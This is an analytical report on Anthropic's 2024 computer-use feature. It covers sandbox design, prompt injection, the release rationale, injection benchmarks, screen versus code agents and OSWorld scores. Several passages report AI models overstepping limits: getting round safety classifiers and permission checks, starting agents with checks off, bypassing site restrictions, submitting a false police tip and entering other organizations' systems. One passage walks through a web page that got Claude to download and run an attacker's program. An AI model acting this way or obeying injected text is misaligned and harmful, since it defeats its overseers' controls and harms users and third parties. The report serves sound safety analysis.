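The settings folder also weakened the separation. It was on the developer's own computer, so the API key and any custom system prompt remained after the developer deleted the container. If a program in that container had changed the saved prompt, Claude would have started its next session in a new container with the altered instructions.

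Anthropic also told developers that the demo could serve only one session at a time and that they might have to reset it between sessions. Without a reset, Claude could begin a task with downloads, open windows and browser logins left over from the previous task. This is a nuisance on a developer's laptop, but in a product with several customers it could expose one customer's documents to the next.

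Developers could protect the keys by moving them out of the container along with the loop. In 2024 this was mostly a precaution against accidents and attackers, but some newer models have interfered with their own controls. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on Anthropic's September 2026 system card (the technical document for a release), describes Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks to finish tasks. In fewer than 0.01% of cases, it started helper agents with the checks switched off.

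### Why a screenshot can carry orders

Prompt injection exploits the fact that a language model receives its instructions and its data in the same form, so it may follow instructions that appear in the data. Claude gets the system prompt, the user's task and the latest screenshot as one long sequence. Labels mark where each part came from, and the model is trained to give some parts more weight than others, but nothing guarantees that it will.

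Claude has to follow many of the instructions it sees on the screen, such as a form's directions for writing the date or an error message's advice to reload the page, so telling it to ignore them all wouldn't work. It must judge which instructions serve the user's task, and an attacker can write instructions that only appear to serve it.

An agent with a screen and a shell is especially vulnerable to malicious instructions in what it reads. Strangers write much of what appears on a screen, including adverts, emails and product reviews. The instructions may also be part of a picture, where a filter that searches the page's code won't find them. A chatbot that follows them gives the user a bad answer, but Claude could also click, type and run commands, possibly in a browser where the user had logged in.

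Anthropic trained the October 2024 model on adversarial conversations and built internal tests of injection attacks. Its Model Card Addendum, however, defined the attack as the work of "a malicious user" and reported that the model had improved at recognizing adversarial prompts from users. With computer use, the attacker is usually whoever wrote the page the model is reading, and the user is the victim. Training against one kind of attacker may help against the other, but Anthropic published no success rates for either kind of attack.

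### A demonstration within three days

The security researcher Johann Rehberger soon tested this on the demo. In Embrace The Red's *ZombAIs* (2024), he describes how a web page got Claude to download a program and run it. The program connected the container to a server he controlled, which let him send commands to the machine remotely.

Claude resisted Rehberger's first attempts to have it fetch the program, objecting that the source was untrusted, but complied with a later one. Rehberger gave no success rate, so his test shows that the attack was possible and fairly easy for an expert, but not how often it would work.

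Rehberger called the weakness "a fundamental design problem" in applications built on language models, and credited Anthropic with being open about it. Willison (2024), who linked to the demonstration in his 25 October post *ZombAIs*, thought the attack should surprise nobody who had been paying attention. Anthropic had specifically warned of this, but Willison still found it "somewhat jarring" to see how little effort the attack took.

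The container limited the damage by keeping Rehberger's program away from the rest of the user's files. But a real attacker in that position would have had a machine with an open internet connection, and probably the developer's API key.

### Four precautions

Anthropic recommended four precautions at launch. The table sets each one against an attack like Rehberger's.

| Precaution | What it would do | What it leaves open |
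|---|---|---|
| Use a dedicated virtual machine or container with minimal privileges | Keep the attacker's program off the user's own desktop | Accounts that Claude uses from inside the container |
| Keep sensitive data, such as logins, away from the model | Leave the attacker little to steal | Many useful tasks, which need a login |
| Limit internet access to a list of approved domains | Block the attacker's page, unless it is on an approved site | Text that strangers put on approved sites, such as emails and reviews |
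| Have a person confirm decisions with real consequences | Give someone a chance to stop the program from running | Decisions that nobody recognizes as consequential in time |

The reference implementation applied only the first of these, and only partly. It had no list of approved domains and no confirmation step, so developers had to add both themselves. Anthropic also asked developers to explain the risks to their users and get consent before enabling computer use in a product.

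The second precaution limits Claude's usefulness the most. Without an account, Claude can look for a café in Buenos Aires, but it can't order food, answer email or update a company's supplier records. A developer could give it a separate account with few permissions, which would limit the potential harm while still allowing the task.

In its current documentation, Anthropic repeats the four precautions almost word for word and still warns that Claude will sometimes follow commands in a page or image even when they conflict with the user's instructions. It has added training against prompt injection and the classifiers that steer Claude to check with the user. Anthropic acknowledges that these checks don't suit every product, particularly those with no person in the loop, and lets developers ask its support staff to switch them off. This defence therefore helps least when Claude runs unattended,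 although that is probably when it is most needed.

### When the user is the problem

The four precautions are intended for well-meaning users. Anthropic also tested what a malicious user might do with the 2024 release. Its testers identified four kinds of abuse: creating accounts in bulk, distributing content in bulk, getting past age checks and filling in forms abusively. They judged none of these risks imminent.

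The cost of running Claude supports that judgement. Suppose it takes 20 calls to sign up for an account, with one screenshot per call and no caching. At 2024 prices, the input would cost about 72 cents:

(190 screenshots × 1,050 tokens + 20 × 2,094 tokens) × $3 per million ≈ $0.72.

Claude would also have failed at many of these sign-ups. A spammer would have done better with an ordinary script.

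Anthropic nevertheless added restrictions, partly because the US presidential election was two weeks away. It monitored requests for election-related activity and set up systems for "nudging" Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. Anthropic wrote in its developer documentation that it was also limiting Claude's ability to create accounts on social platforms. It also built classifiers to detect users who were breaking its rules through computer use, whereas the later classifiers look for injected text.

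Anthropic couldn't rely on the demo to enforce such limits, because anyone could edit it. For instance, abhinavpola labelled the posted copy a "jailbroken version", meaning it gets around the model's restrictions. Anthropic did not explain how its own nudging worked or how often it failed.

The model also refused less than its predecessor. In one collection of chat prompts, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to refuse 10.8% of the toxic prompts, three times the June version's 3.6%. It also wrongly refused fewer of the harmless prompts, 5.3% compared with 11.0%. Anthropic's testers covered 14 policy areas in six languages and found the overall rate of harmful answers similar or slightly better. The refusal percentages come from chat, so they are a poor guide to how Claude would treat a harmful task on a desktop.

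### The case for releasing it early

Anthropic released computer use knowing that Claude might follow instructions from someone other than the user, and defended the decision in its launch post with a three-premise argument.

Anthropic argued that computer use mainly lowers the barrier to using skills a model already has. For example, a model that can write a misleading message can now also post it, but computer use doesn't make the message more misleading. It therefore expected present-day harms rather than a new kind of catastrophe.

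Lowering a barrier can still matter a great deal, because people can already carry out all four abuses on Anthropic's list by hand, and the main obstacle is the labour. Anthropic answered that the 2024 model couldn't work at a scale that would add to existing risks. That was reasonable for a model that failed most of its benchmark tasks, but it becomes less reasonable as models improve.

A graphical interface may also change what a model will do. In February 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*, Anthropic reported that two of its models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, were more open to harmful misuse when they worked through a graphical interface. The models had sometimes knowingly given small amounts of help towards serious crimes. A graphical interface doesn't give a model any new knowledge of chemistry, but if a model is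 more compliant on a desktop than in a chat, the desktop adds a risk that chat tests will miss.

The second premise was that the model remained at AI Safety Level 2, the standard for Anthropic's models at the time. These levels come from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which commits the company to stronger safeguards as its models become more dangerous. Level 3 requires tighter security and stricter controls on use, because a model at that level could contribute to a catastrophe.

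Anthropic considered three areas:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.** Being able to use a computer was unlikely to raise extreme risks much unless the model also did well enough on tests of dangerous knowledge and skills.
- **Cyberattacks.** The skill might help novices run attack scripts through a graphical interface, but people who needed that help probably lacked the other knowledge for an extreme attack.
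- **Autonomy.** Anthropic used software engineering as its early warning, and clicking did not seem to be a necessary step towards that skill.

The US and UK AI Safety Institutes tested the model before release, and the evaluation organization METR also assessed it, but the addendum gives none of their results. Anthropic called its own reasoning preliminary, but it holds up well for October 2024. The model did well on the coding test with no screen, which supports the point about autonomy.

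But the levels measure catastrophic risk, and an attack like Rehberger's is well below that threshold. An attacker can therefore take over a developer's machine through a model that is still at Level 2. The premise rules out the worst outcomes but doesn't show that lesser harms were acceptable. For those, Anthropic relied on the beta label and on developers following its advice.

Its third premise was that computer use might increase the risks from future, more dangerous models, so it was better to introduce the skill and start addressing its problems while the stakes were low. Anthropic could instead have studied those problems in private. Its safety team had already identified prompt injection, so Rehberger confirmed a risk the company had warned about. Anthropic could reply that outsiders try things a company doesn't think of, and that a laboratory can't reproduce the whole web. The company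 later improved its training and added classifiers, but it has not shown how much the beta contributed to either.

Anthropic also had less time than readers might infer from the argument. In May 2025, seven months after the release, it applied Level 3 safeguards to a model for the first time, Claude Opus 4, and it still had not solved prompt injection. Seven months of experience was better than none if it taught Anthropic something that private testing would have missed.

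The argument justifies a limited beta for developers better than the container that came with it. Anthropic could have kept the keys outside the container and made developers choose which sites to allow, and still learned most of what it hoped to learn.

### Injection rates in 2026

Anthropic now tests malicious computer use and resistance to prompt injection separately, as in its system card for Claude Opus 5. The company did not report how often injections succeeded against the October 2024 model, so the total improvement since then is unknown.

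*Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes a 19-scenario test by the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A single prompt injection attempt succeeded about 18% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6 and about 14% against Claude Sonnet 4.6. The summary gives both 0.1% and 0.6% for Mythos Preview, perhaps because the second figure is for the model with extended reasoning switched on.

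The 0.6% figure comes with a rate for attackers who get 100 attempts, which is 4.8%. If every attempt had an independent 0.6% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once

1 − 0.994¹⁰⁰ ≈ 45%

of the time. The much lower result suggests that a few scenarios account for most of the successes, while the model resists almost everything in the others. Averages like these can therefore mislead a developer whose product happens to resemble one of the weak scenarios. The most vulnerable of the 14 models in the comparison, one of Google's Gemini models, gave way 75.6% of the time within 100 attempts.

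These rates are for agents in general. An agent with a browser, a shell and a full desktop could be easier or harder to attack, so the rates are only a rough guide to computer use.

Other system cards from 2026 also report better resistance to injection. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted injection better than Sonnet 4.6, and in June that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, though its scores on computer-use safety tests fell between those of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview. The September commentary noted a further improvement for Mythos 5.1. Refusal rates for malicious requests have changed less. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 refused malicious computer-use tasks about as often as other recent models.

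An attack success rate below 1% is a large improvement for one user on one page, but an attacker can reach many users at once. If 10,000 agents read the same malicious page and 0.6% follow its instructions, the attacker gains control of 60 machines.

### Real websites and real forms

Prompt injection requires an attacker, but in 2026 Anthropic found that Claude had taken unintended actions on other people's websites while trying to complete its tasks.

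Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) sorts Claude's unintended actions into four groups. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its web-fetching tool. US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites involved. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House.

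In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 used a police department's tip form to write about a homicide, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." It left the name and contact fields blank, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026). The tip was false, and the department was Philadelphia's, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA reported.

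In 2024 Anthropic listed abusive form filling as something a malicious user might make Claude do, and tried to steer Claude away from government websites. Two years later, Claude sent a false tip to the police during Anthropic's own work. Some of the cases involved the web-fetching tool rather than clicking on a screen. The 2024 container would not have prevented any of them, because it protected the person running Claude and these actions affected other people over the internet.

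Anthropic judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the incidents it had reported earlier in the year. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four of those incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests, and their instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected to the open internet. The 2024 model had received a similar assurance through the API that its environment was a sandbox, and it had no way to check.

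Anthropic found the first three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed a set of tests that also had internet access, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. The wider search found no other incidents of similar or greater severity. The fourth precaution recommends that a person confirm consequential actions in advance, but a person can't confirm every one at that volume.

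These incidents partly support Anthropic's argument for early release, because they involved real websites that a closed test would not have contained. They also show that much remained unsolved after two years. InternetUA reported that Anthropic still considered its alignment training, which teaches a model to act as its developers intend, insufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

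Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. InternetUA added that the cutoff applied to all of these evaluations until Anthropic was confident it could control its agents.

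## Should a general agent use the screen or write code?

Anthropic released the computer tool together with a shell and a text editor, although it presented computer use as a way to do without special tools. Anthropic wrote in its launch post that developers had until then "made tools fit the model" by building custom environments with specially designed tools. It said they could now "make the model fit the tools", with Claude using existing software as a person does.

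The post doesn't set out its reasons step by step, but the argument seems to rest on three claims:

1. Developers make most software for people, and much of it has no programming interface that an agent could call instead.
2. A model that learns to use a mouse and keyboard can carry the skill from one program to another.
3. Developers can't build a special tool for every task.

If these are all true, an agent that works through the screen can use more software, with less engineering, than one that needs special tools. But a shell is a general-purpose tool. Once a developer has connected it, the model can write a program for almost any job that involves files or data. Anthropic's argument leaves out the shell, which is the strongest competitor to screen control.

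### Software without a programming interface

*Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu et al., 2024) tested how well an agent can complete web tasks through APIs. It used WebArena, a benchmark with sandboxed websites including a shop, a map, a discussion forum and a version of GitLab, where programmers store code. In a sample of 100 tasks, 50 were impossible through APIs alone. GitLab had 988 endpoints, each a separate operation that a program can request. The forum initially had 18, none of which let an agent vote on a post.

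Many web pages get their data by sending requests to a server, and a program can often send the same requests, even if the site's owner never documented the interface. *Internal APIs Are All You Need* (2026) proposes that agents discover these undocumented interfaces and share them. Song, Xu and colleagues extracted undocumented calls from a site's code by hand. Using such interfaces would let agents work with more sites without a browser, but a site's owner could change or block them at any time.

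For business software, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. The customer whose claims workflow fell to 13 minutes said in Anthropic's announcement that its agents work in healthcare and insurance systems with no API. Nobody seems to have measured how common such systems are.

### Does the skill transfer?

At launch, Anthropic's evidence that Claude's computer skills transferred between programs was that it had trained on a few simple ones and could then use others. *GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests transfer more broadly, with 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications. Working only through the screen, GPT-5.4 completed between 42.9% and 88.2% of the tasks, depending on the category. The 12 categories included audio editing, 3D modelling and spreadsheets.

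Claude Opus 4.7 was less consistent, and its results suggest that a model that can operate a mouse in any program may still be bad at a particular one. It completed 81.6% of the audio tasks but only 15.0% of those in Zoom, the video-calling program.

The researchers also tested whether GPT-5.4 failed because it didn't know the programs. For 176 tasks, they added the menu paths and the order of the steps to the instructions. The success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%, although the average time fell by a fifth. The model evidently spent less time looking for commands, but it still had to find each control on the screen and complete a long sequence of steps without a mistake.

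### The cost of special tools

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) shows how much work special tools take. The researchers wanted tools for the applications in the OSWorld benchmark, such as one that installs an extension in the code editor VS Code with a single call. OpenAI's o3 model wrote programs to solve the benchmark's tasks, and the researchers turned 72 working solutions into tools. They collected another 192 from existing sources, and at least two people reviewed each tool. The 158 tools that remained covered seven applications and could make 250 of the 361 tasks more efficient.

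Giving a model more tools can also lower its success rate. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 20.5% of the tasks when it received only the tools for the current application, but 15.5% when it received all 158. The researchers attribute the drop to the length of the tool descriptions, which made the model less likely to use any tool.

Zhou and colleagues found that the ready-made command tools for their 18 applications could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the grading scripts checked. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, then repaired the tools, and the best command-based agent's success rate rose from 48.2% to 69.3%. Codex had access to the grading conditions, so the researchers treat 69.3% as an upper bound.

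These projects support Anthropic's claim that special tools take a lot of work to build, but they also weaken it, because models wrote many of the tools. Anthropic has also invested in the tool-based approach. In November 2024, a month after releasing computer use, it introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools and data.

### The case against clicking

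While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude stopped a long screen recording with an accidental click and lost all the footage. In another recording, it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

An agent that writes commands doesn't risk pressing a neighbouring button, though a bad command can also do damage. Command-based agents are usually faster. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, the best screen-only agent averaged 456 seconds per task, and the best command-based agent averaged 188.

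### Twelve rows in a spreadsheet

Suppose a user gives Claude 12 expenses, each with a date, a supplier and an amount, and wants these 36 values entered in an empty spreadsheet that is open in LibreOffice Calc.

With the 2024 computer tool, Claude could enter each value by moving the pointer to a cell, clicking it and typing. With a screenshot at the start and a save at the end, this takes

1 + 36 × 3 + 1 = 110 calls.

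Claude needs far fewer calls to fill in a spreadsheet if it uses the keyboard. In Calc, Tab moves to the next cell, and Return then moves to the start of the next row. The type action can include both keys in its text, so Claude can click the first cell and then enter a row, or even the whole table, in one call.

With the bash tool, Claude can run a short Python script that saves the rows as a CSV file, a plain-text table that Calc can open:

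```python
import csv
rows = [
    ("2024-10-01", "Acme Paper", 120.50),
    # 11 more rows
]
with open("/tmp/expenses.csv", "w", newline="") as f:
    csv.writer(f).writerows(rows)
```

A second call can print the file so that Claude can check it.

| Method | Tool calls |
|---|---|
| Click each cell and type its value | 110 |
| Click the first cell, then type one row per call | 16 |
| Click the first cell, then type the whole table in one call | 5 |
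| Write the file with a script and print it | 2 |

Clicking every cell accounts for most of the difference between 110 calls and two. An agent that types carefully, without clicking each cell, needs almost as few calls as the script, at least for 12 rows. But typing is riskier than running the script, because Calc can complete a name from an earlier row. If one supplier is "Acme Paper" and a later one is "Acme", Calc may change the second to "Acme Paper".

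The script's advantage grows with the amount of data. For 1,200 rows of 30 characters, xdotool would take over seven minutes to type the text (36,000 × 0.012 seconds), and the model would have to write out every character. If the data were already in a file, a script could read the file and would still take two calls.

The script is also limited to CSV, which can't store formatting or multiple sheets, so adding the rows to an existing workbook would take a more complicated program.

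### The same rows in a supplier form

Now suppose the 12 rows are new suppliers, each with a name, an email address and a country, and the user wants to register them in another company's web portal. The portal has no API or file import. Claude could still write the rows to a CSV file, but the suppliers wouldn't be in the portal until someone submitted its form 12 times.

With the 2024 tool, Claude could move to the first field, click it, type the three values with tabs between them, and press Return to submit. That is four calls per supplier, or 49 in total with the first screenshot. Claude could save 12 calls by including Return in the typed text, but then it couldn't check each form before submitting it.

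A developer could avoid screenshots by using a program that reads the page's code and fills in the fields directly. This doesn't work if the user can reach the portal only through a remote-desktop window, which shows a picture of another computer's screen. Claude would then have to click and type, although a script could still find duplicates and malformed email addresses beforehand.

### Experiments on the same tasks

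Several groups have tested agents that work in different ways on the same tasks. The table gives their success rates, which are comparable only within a row.

| Agent and tasks | Screen or browser only | Code, APIs or commands only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, WebArena | 14.8% | 29.2% | 38.9% |
| CoAct-1, OSWorld | 50.7% | 35.7% | 60.8% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet, OSWorld, up to 50 steps | 40.1% | – | 43.3% |
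| OpenAI o3, OSWorld, up to 15 steps | 8.3% | – | 20.4% |
| GPT-5.4, 440 matched desktop tasks | 59.1% | 24.3% | – |

The WebArena results come from Song, Xu and colleagues. Their browsing agent read each page's accessibility tree, so they did not compare APIs with an agent that works from screenshots. On GitLab, adding a browser to the API agent barely changed its score (43.9% to 44.4%). On the forum, adding a browser raised the score from 18.9% to 51.9%, even though the researchers had already added 13 endpoints to the forum's API.

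One task was to count a user's contributions to a project. The browsing agent ran out of its 15 steps while scrolling, but the API agent needed only three lines of code. To delete a product's negative reviews, the mixed agent found the product through the API and then used the browser, because the API couldn't delete reviews. But the mixed agent didn't always choose well. When asked for the email address of a project's top contributor, it tried only the browser and failed, although one API call would have been enough.

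*CoAct-1* (Song, Dai et al., 2025) divided the work among three models. One planned the task and gave each part to either a programmer, which wrote Python or shell scripts, or an operator, which used the screen. The code-only version averaged 1.14 steps on the tasks it completed, but many of those were probably easy. It completed only 16.2% of the tasks in the web browser, email program and media player.

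The planner may have helped more than the code did. OpenAI's screen-operating model scored 31.4% on its own and 50.7% with the planner, and adding the programmer raised the score by another 10 points. The step limits differed, so these gains only roughly show how much each part contributed.

In tests by Jia and colleagues, special tools helped most with models that were weak at using the screen. The tools more than doubled o3's score but added only 3.2 points to Claude 4 Sonnet's. Many of the tools came from solutions to the benchmark's own tasks, so the gains might be smaller on other work.

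The screen's large apparent lead in the last row of the table comes from a test in which Zhou and colleagues let the command-based agents make changes only through the supplied tools, not by editing files directly. GPT-5.4's score of 0.0% on spreadsheets with those tools is therefore no evidence of how a script like the one above would perform. In a sample of 80 failures by the best command-based agent, the researchers traced 93.8% to gaps or faults in the tools.

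Commands can suit even a visual task. One task was to create a four-page diagram in draw.io. The screen-only agents ran out of steps after drawing part of it, while the command-based agents created the pages, shapes and connectors directly. But in the audio editor Audacity, the screen-only agents added four chapter labels that the command tools couldn't save reliably.

### An agent that can do without screenshots

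In *Hybrid Computer Use*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents code, the accessibility tree and the screen, and let the model choose among them. They then removed one option at a time. GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% on OSWorld with all three, 62.8% without the tree and 66.1% without the screen. Removing the screen made no measurable difference to the score, but the agent needed 12% more steps.

This result counts against the view that a desktop agent must look at pixels. It counts less against the idea of fitting the model to existing software, because the agent worked from an accessibility tree, which describes the same buttons and fields that a person uses.

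Models also differed in how often they used the tree rather than the screen. When they used one of the two, GPT-5.4 chose the tree 80% of the time, while Claude Opus 5.5 chose the screen 94% of the time. The researchers don't explain the difference, but one reason could be that Anthropic trains Claude with its own computer tool.

On OSWorld 2.0, a 2026 benchmark with longer tasks, Claude Opus 5 fully completed 35.2% of tasks with the mixed interface, compared with its official score of 31.4% with ordinary screen control. The average cost per task also fell, from $28.43 to $22.67. The surrounding programs differed too, so the choice of interface may not explain the whole gain.

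Researchers have also begun training models to switch between the screen and code. *CUA-Universe* (2026) provides tasks in which a model can operate the same application through both the screen and the command line, because models trained on one don't automatically learn the other. *HybridCUA* (2026) reports that this kind of training made a model more successful and more efficient. The *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar agent that processes data with commands and checks the final output on the screen.

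### Using the screen to check a command

A command can run without an error and still produce the wrong result. In the spreadsheet example, printing the CSV file would show the amount 120.50 correctly. But if Calc were set to a language that uses decimal commas, Calc might treat the amount as text and leave it out of a total. Claude could discover this by looking at the open spreadsheet.

In one run from *WeaveBench* (2026), a benchmark for mixed agents, Claude Opus 4.7 changed a desktop setting in a graphical editor and confirmed the new value with a command. It then applied the remaining ten settings with commands, which was faster, and checked them on the screen.

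Wang and colleagues found a similar division of labour in GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. In about 30% of the tasks where these models used the screen, they used it only to take screenshots, and did all their clicking and typing through the accessibility tree. In one task, a model used a screenshot to confirm a value that was missing from the tree's feedback.

A screenshot helps only if the model notices the error, which Claude failed to do in the 2024 Excel test.

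### What OpenAI and Anthropic offer now

OpenAI recommends letting GPT-6 Astra write code that operates the interface. The code can use PyAutoGUI, a Python library that controls the mouse and keyboard, or Playwright, which controls a web browser. OpenAI still supports a computer tool with separate clicks and keystrokes.

With PyAutoGUI, the model could enter all 12 suppliers in one call. This is an invented example:

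```python
for name, email, country in suppliers:
    pyautogui.click(420, 310)    # the Name field
    for value in (name, email, country):
        pyautogui.write(value)
        pyautogui.press("tab")
    pyautogui.press("enter")     # the Submit button
    time.sleep(2)
```

The model is writing code, but it still has to find the Name field in a screenshot. The loop has no way to detect whether a submission worked, so if the first one produced an error message, the script would keep typing the other 11 suppliers into whatever was on the screen. OpenAI therefore tells the model to check the screen after a short group of actions, which might mean after each supplier.

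Anthropic has added a separate tool for the web, described in *Browser use tool*. With it, Claude can request a page's accessibility tree as text, in which every element has a label such as `ref_3`. Claude can then click an element or set a field's value without working out coordinates. For the supplier form, Claude could fill in three fields and press the button in a single reply.

The labels also make some mistakes easier to catch. If the page has changed and `ref_3` no longer exists, the developer's program can return an error, whereas a click at the old coordinates would land on whatever had replaced the button. Anthropic also says that reading the tree often uses fewer tokens than a screenshot.

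Claude can still use screenshots and coordinates in this tool, and sometimes has to. Anthropic says the tree often doesn't describe things such as remote-desktop windows, embedded video and content that a page draws as an image.

Anthropic now treats screen control as a last resort in its products. Its documentation for Claude Code calls computer use "the broadest and slowest" way to work with an application. Claude tries an MCP connection first, then the shell, then the browser, and uses the screen only if none of those applies. Claude Cowork follows a similar order, starting with ready-made connections to services such as Gmail and Slack, which Anthropic describes as the fastest and most reliable option.

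### Which version of the claim survives

Agents that combine screen use with tools made for models generally beat screen-only agents in these experiments, and Anthropic's own products try those tools first. This evidence goes against the claim that models should use software as a person would instead.

A general agent still needs some way to use software that its developers didn't prepare for it, such as the supplier portal or the insurance systems that Anthropic's customer described. It can often do this through the accessibility tree, without screenshots, but an agent that can't see the screen is stuck when a program doesn't describe its controls.

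## The OSWorld results at launch

Anthropic's main evidence that Claude could complete whole tasks through the screen was the model's score on OSWorld. Claude completed 14.9% of the tasks with a limit of 15 steps, and 22% with a limit of 50 steps and a better prompt. People completed 72.36%.

### How OSWorld sets up and grades a task

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) wrote the 369 Ubuntu desktop tasks in *OSWorld*. They took many from forums, tutorials and how-to videos, and adapted 84 from other benchmarks. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours preparing the tasks and the checks for them.

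Before each task, the benchmark restores a virtual machine to a saved state, downloads any files the task needs and opens the right programs, so the agent often starts in the middle of someone's work. Epoch AI, a research group that has reviewed the benchmark, shows a task in which a presentation is already open and the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

The agent then works until it declares the task finished or impossible, or runs out of steps. Xie and colleagues set the limit at 15 steps, which they considered enough for most tasks. Afterwards a script collects evidence, such as a saved spreadsheet, the browser's cookies or a program's settings, and awards a score between 0 and 1. The benchmark has 134 checking functions.

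The script checks only the outcome, so the agent can use any method that works. But the script doesn't detect most side effects, as Xie and colleagues acknowledge. An agent that stopped to look at photos of Yellowstone, as Claude did in one of Anthropic's recordings, could still pass if it finished the task in time.

### One task and its check

OSWorld's documentation includes one task in full. The setup opens Chrome on a blog post about AI agents. The user wants the page saved to the desktop as a PDF, with the default file name and no margins. One way to do it takes a keyboard shortcut and six clicks:

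1. Press Ctrl+P to open the print window.
2. Click "More settings".
3. Click the margins menu.
4. Click "None".
5. Click "Save".
6. Click the desktop folder in the window that opens.
7. Click "Save" again.

The script looks on the desktop for a file called `LLM Powered Autonomous Agents _ Lil'Log.pdf`. It makes its own PDF from the same web address and compares the two with the function `compare_pdfs`. An agent that saved a perfect PDF in the downloads folder would fail.

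The documentation doesn't explain how closely the two files have to match. If the function compares only their text, an agent that got the margins wrong would pass. The task also depends on a live website. If the blog's owner changed the post's title, Chrome would suggest a different file name, and an agent that followed the instruction would fail. The documentation rates the risk of such changes as "medium".

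### What the agent receives and sends

Testers can give the agent a screenshot, the accessibility tree, both, or a screenshot with numbered boxes around the elements and a list of those elements. The choice greatly affected scores when Xie and colleagues tested models in April 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4V, for example, scored 5.26% with screenshots alone and 12.17% with screenshots and the tree, so scores are comparable only between agents with the same inputs.

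Xie and colleagues nevertheless consider screenshots alone the best setting in the long run. Some programs describe their controls poorly, and an accessibility tree can take up tens of thousands of tokens.

The agent replies with Python code for PyAutoGUI, such as `click(300, 540)` or `hotkey('ctrl', 'c')`, or with WAIT, DONE or FAIL. It gets full marks for answering FAIL on the 30 impossible tasks, such as those that ask for a feature the program has dropped or never had.

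### Anthropic's results

Anthropic gave Claude only screenshots. Anthropic's Model Card Addendum reports the results below. The ± figures are the margins of the 95% confidence intervals, in percentage points, and show how uncertain each score is because of the limited number of tasks.

| Category | Claude, 15 steps | Claude, 50 steps and improved prompt | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 54.2% ± 19.9 | 41.7% ± 19.7 | 75.00% |
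| Office | 7.7% ± 4.8 | 17.9% ± 6.9 | 71.79% |
| Daily | 16.7% ± 8.3 | 24.4% ± 9.5 | 70.51% |
| Professional | 24.5% ± 12.0 | 40.8% ± 13.8 | 73.47% |
| Workflow | 7.9% ± 5.3 | 10.9% ± 6.1 | 73.27% |
| Overall | 14.9% ± 3.6 | 22% ± 4.2 | 72.36% |

The office category covers LibreOffice's spreadsheet, document and presentation editors. The daily category covers Chrome, the email program Thunderbird and the media player VLC. The professional category covers the code editor VS Code and the image editor GIMP. Workflow tasks involve several programs.

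Claude did best on the operating-system tasks. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in other models and attributed it to the fact that many of these tasks can be solved with commands, such as one that force-closes a program. In one run, GPT-4V opened a terminal and typed two commands to extract the subtitles from a video. Claude did worst on office and workflow tasks when limited to 15 steps, while people did about equally well in every category.

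### The comparison with other systems

Anthropic gave two scores for the next-best system that used only screenshots, 7.7% in *Developing a computer use model* and 7.8% in its launch announcement. It did not name the system on either page. The 0.1-point difference amounts to less than half a task, so it may come from rounding.

Either way, Claude's score was almost twice as high. It was also higher than any result from April, including the 12.24% that GPT-4 scored using the accessibility tree. But Anthropic claimed the record only for agents that use screenshots alone. *Agent S*, which came out the same month as Claude's launch and ran on the same 369 tasks, also received the accessibility tree. *AgentStore* (2024) describes another system from that month, which its developers tested on OSWorld.

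Anthropic's own progress was larger. In April, Claude 3 Opus had scored 2.42% with screenshots alone. Xie and colleagues found that it made good plans but got the details wrong, for instance by mistaking column B of a spreadsheet for column C. Anthropic addressed part of this weakness by training Claude to click precisely. Anthropic didn't publish a score for the June version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from training in computer use and how much from a generally better model.

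### From percentages to tasks

Xie and colleagues list the number of tasks in each category, so readers can convert the percentages into task counts. The last column gives the number of impossible tasks.

| Category | Tasks | Passed, 15 steps | Passed, 50 steps | Impossible tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 24 | 13 | 10 | 5 |
| Office | 117 | 9 | 21 | 2 |
| Daily | 78 | 13 | 19 | 7 |
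| Professional | 49 | 12 | 20 | 15 |
| Workflow | 101 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| Total | 369 | 55 | 81 | 30 |

Every percentage fits a whole number of tasks, which suggests that Claude attempted each task once per setting and received no partial credit. Anthropic also appears to have used all 369 tasks. OSWorld also allows results for 361 tasks, leaving out eight that need Google Drive, but no whole number of tasks out of 361 gives a score that rounds to 14.9%.

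In the operating-system category, the score fell by 12.5 percentage points, a difference of only three tasks. If Claude's true success rate were the same in both runs and each task were an independent draw, a gap of at least three tasks would appear in almost half of such comparisons. The fall is therefore no evidence that the new settings made Claude worse at these tasks, though extra steps can lower the score if an agent uses them to undo a correct result.

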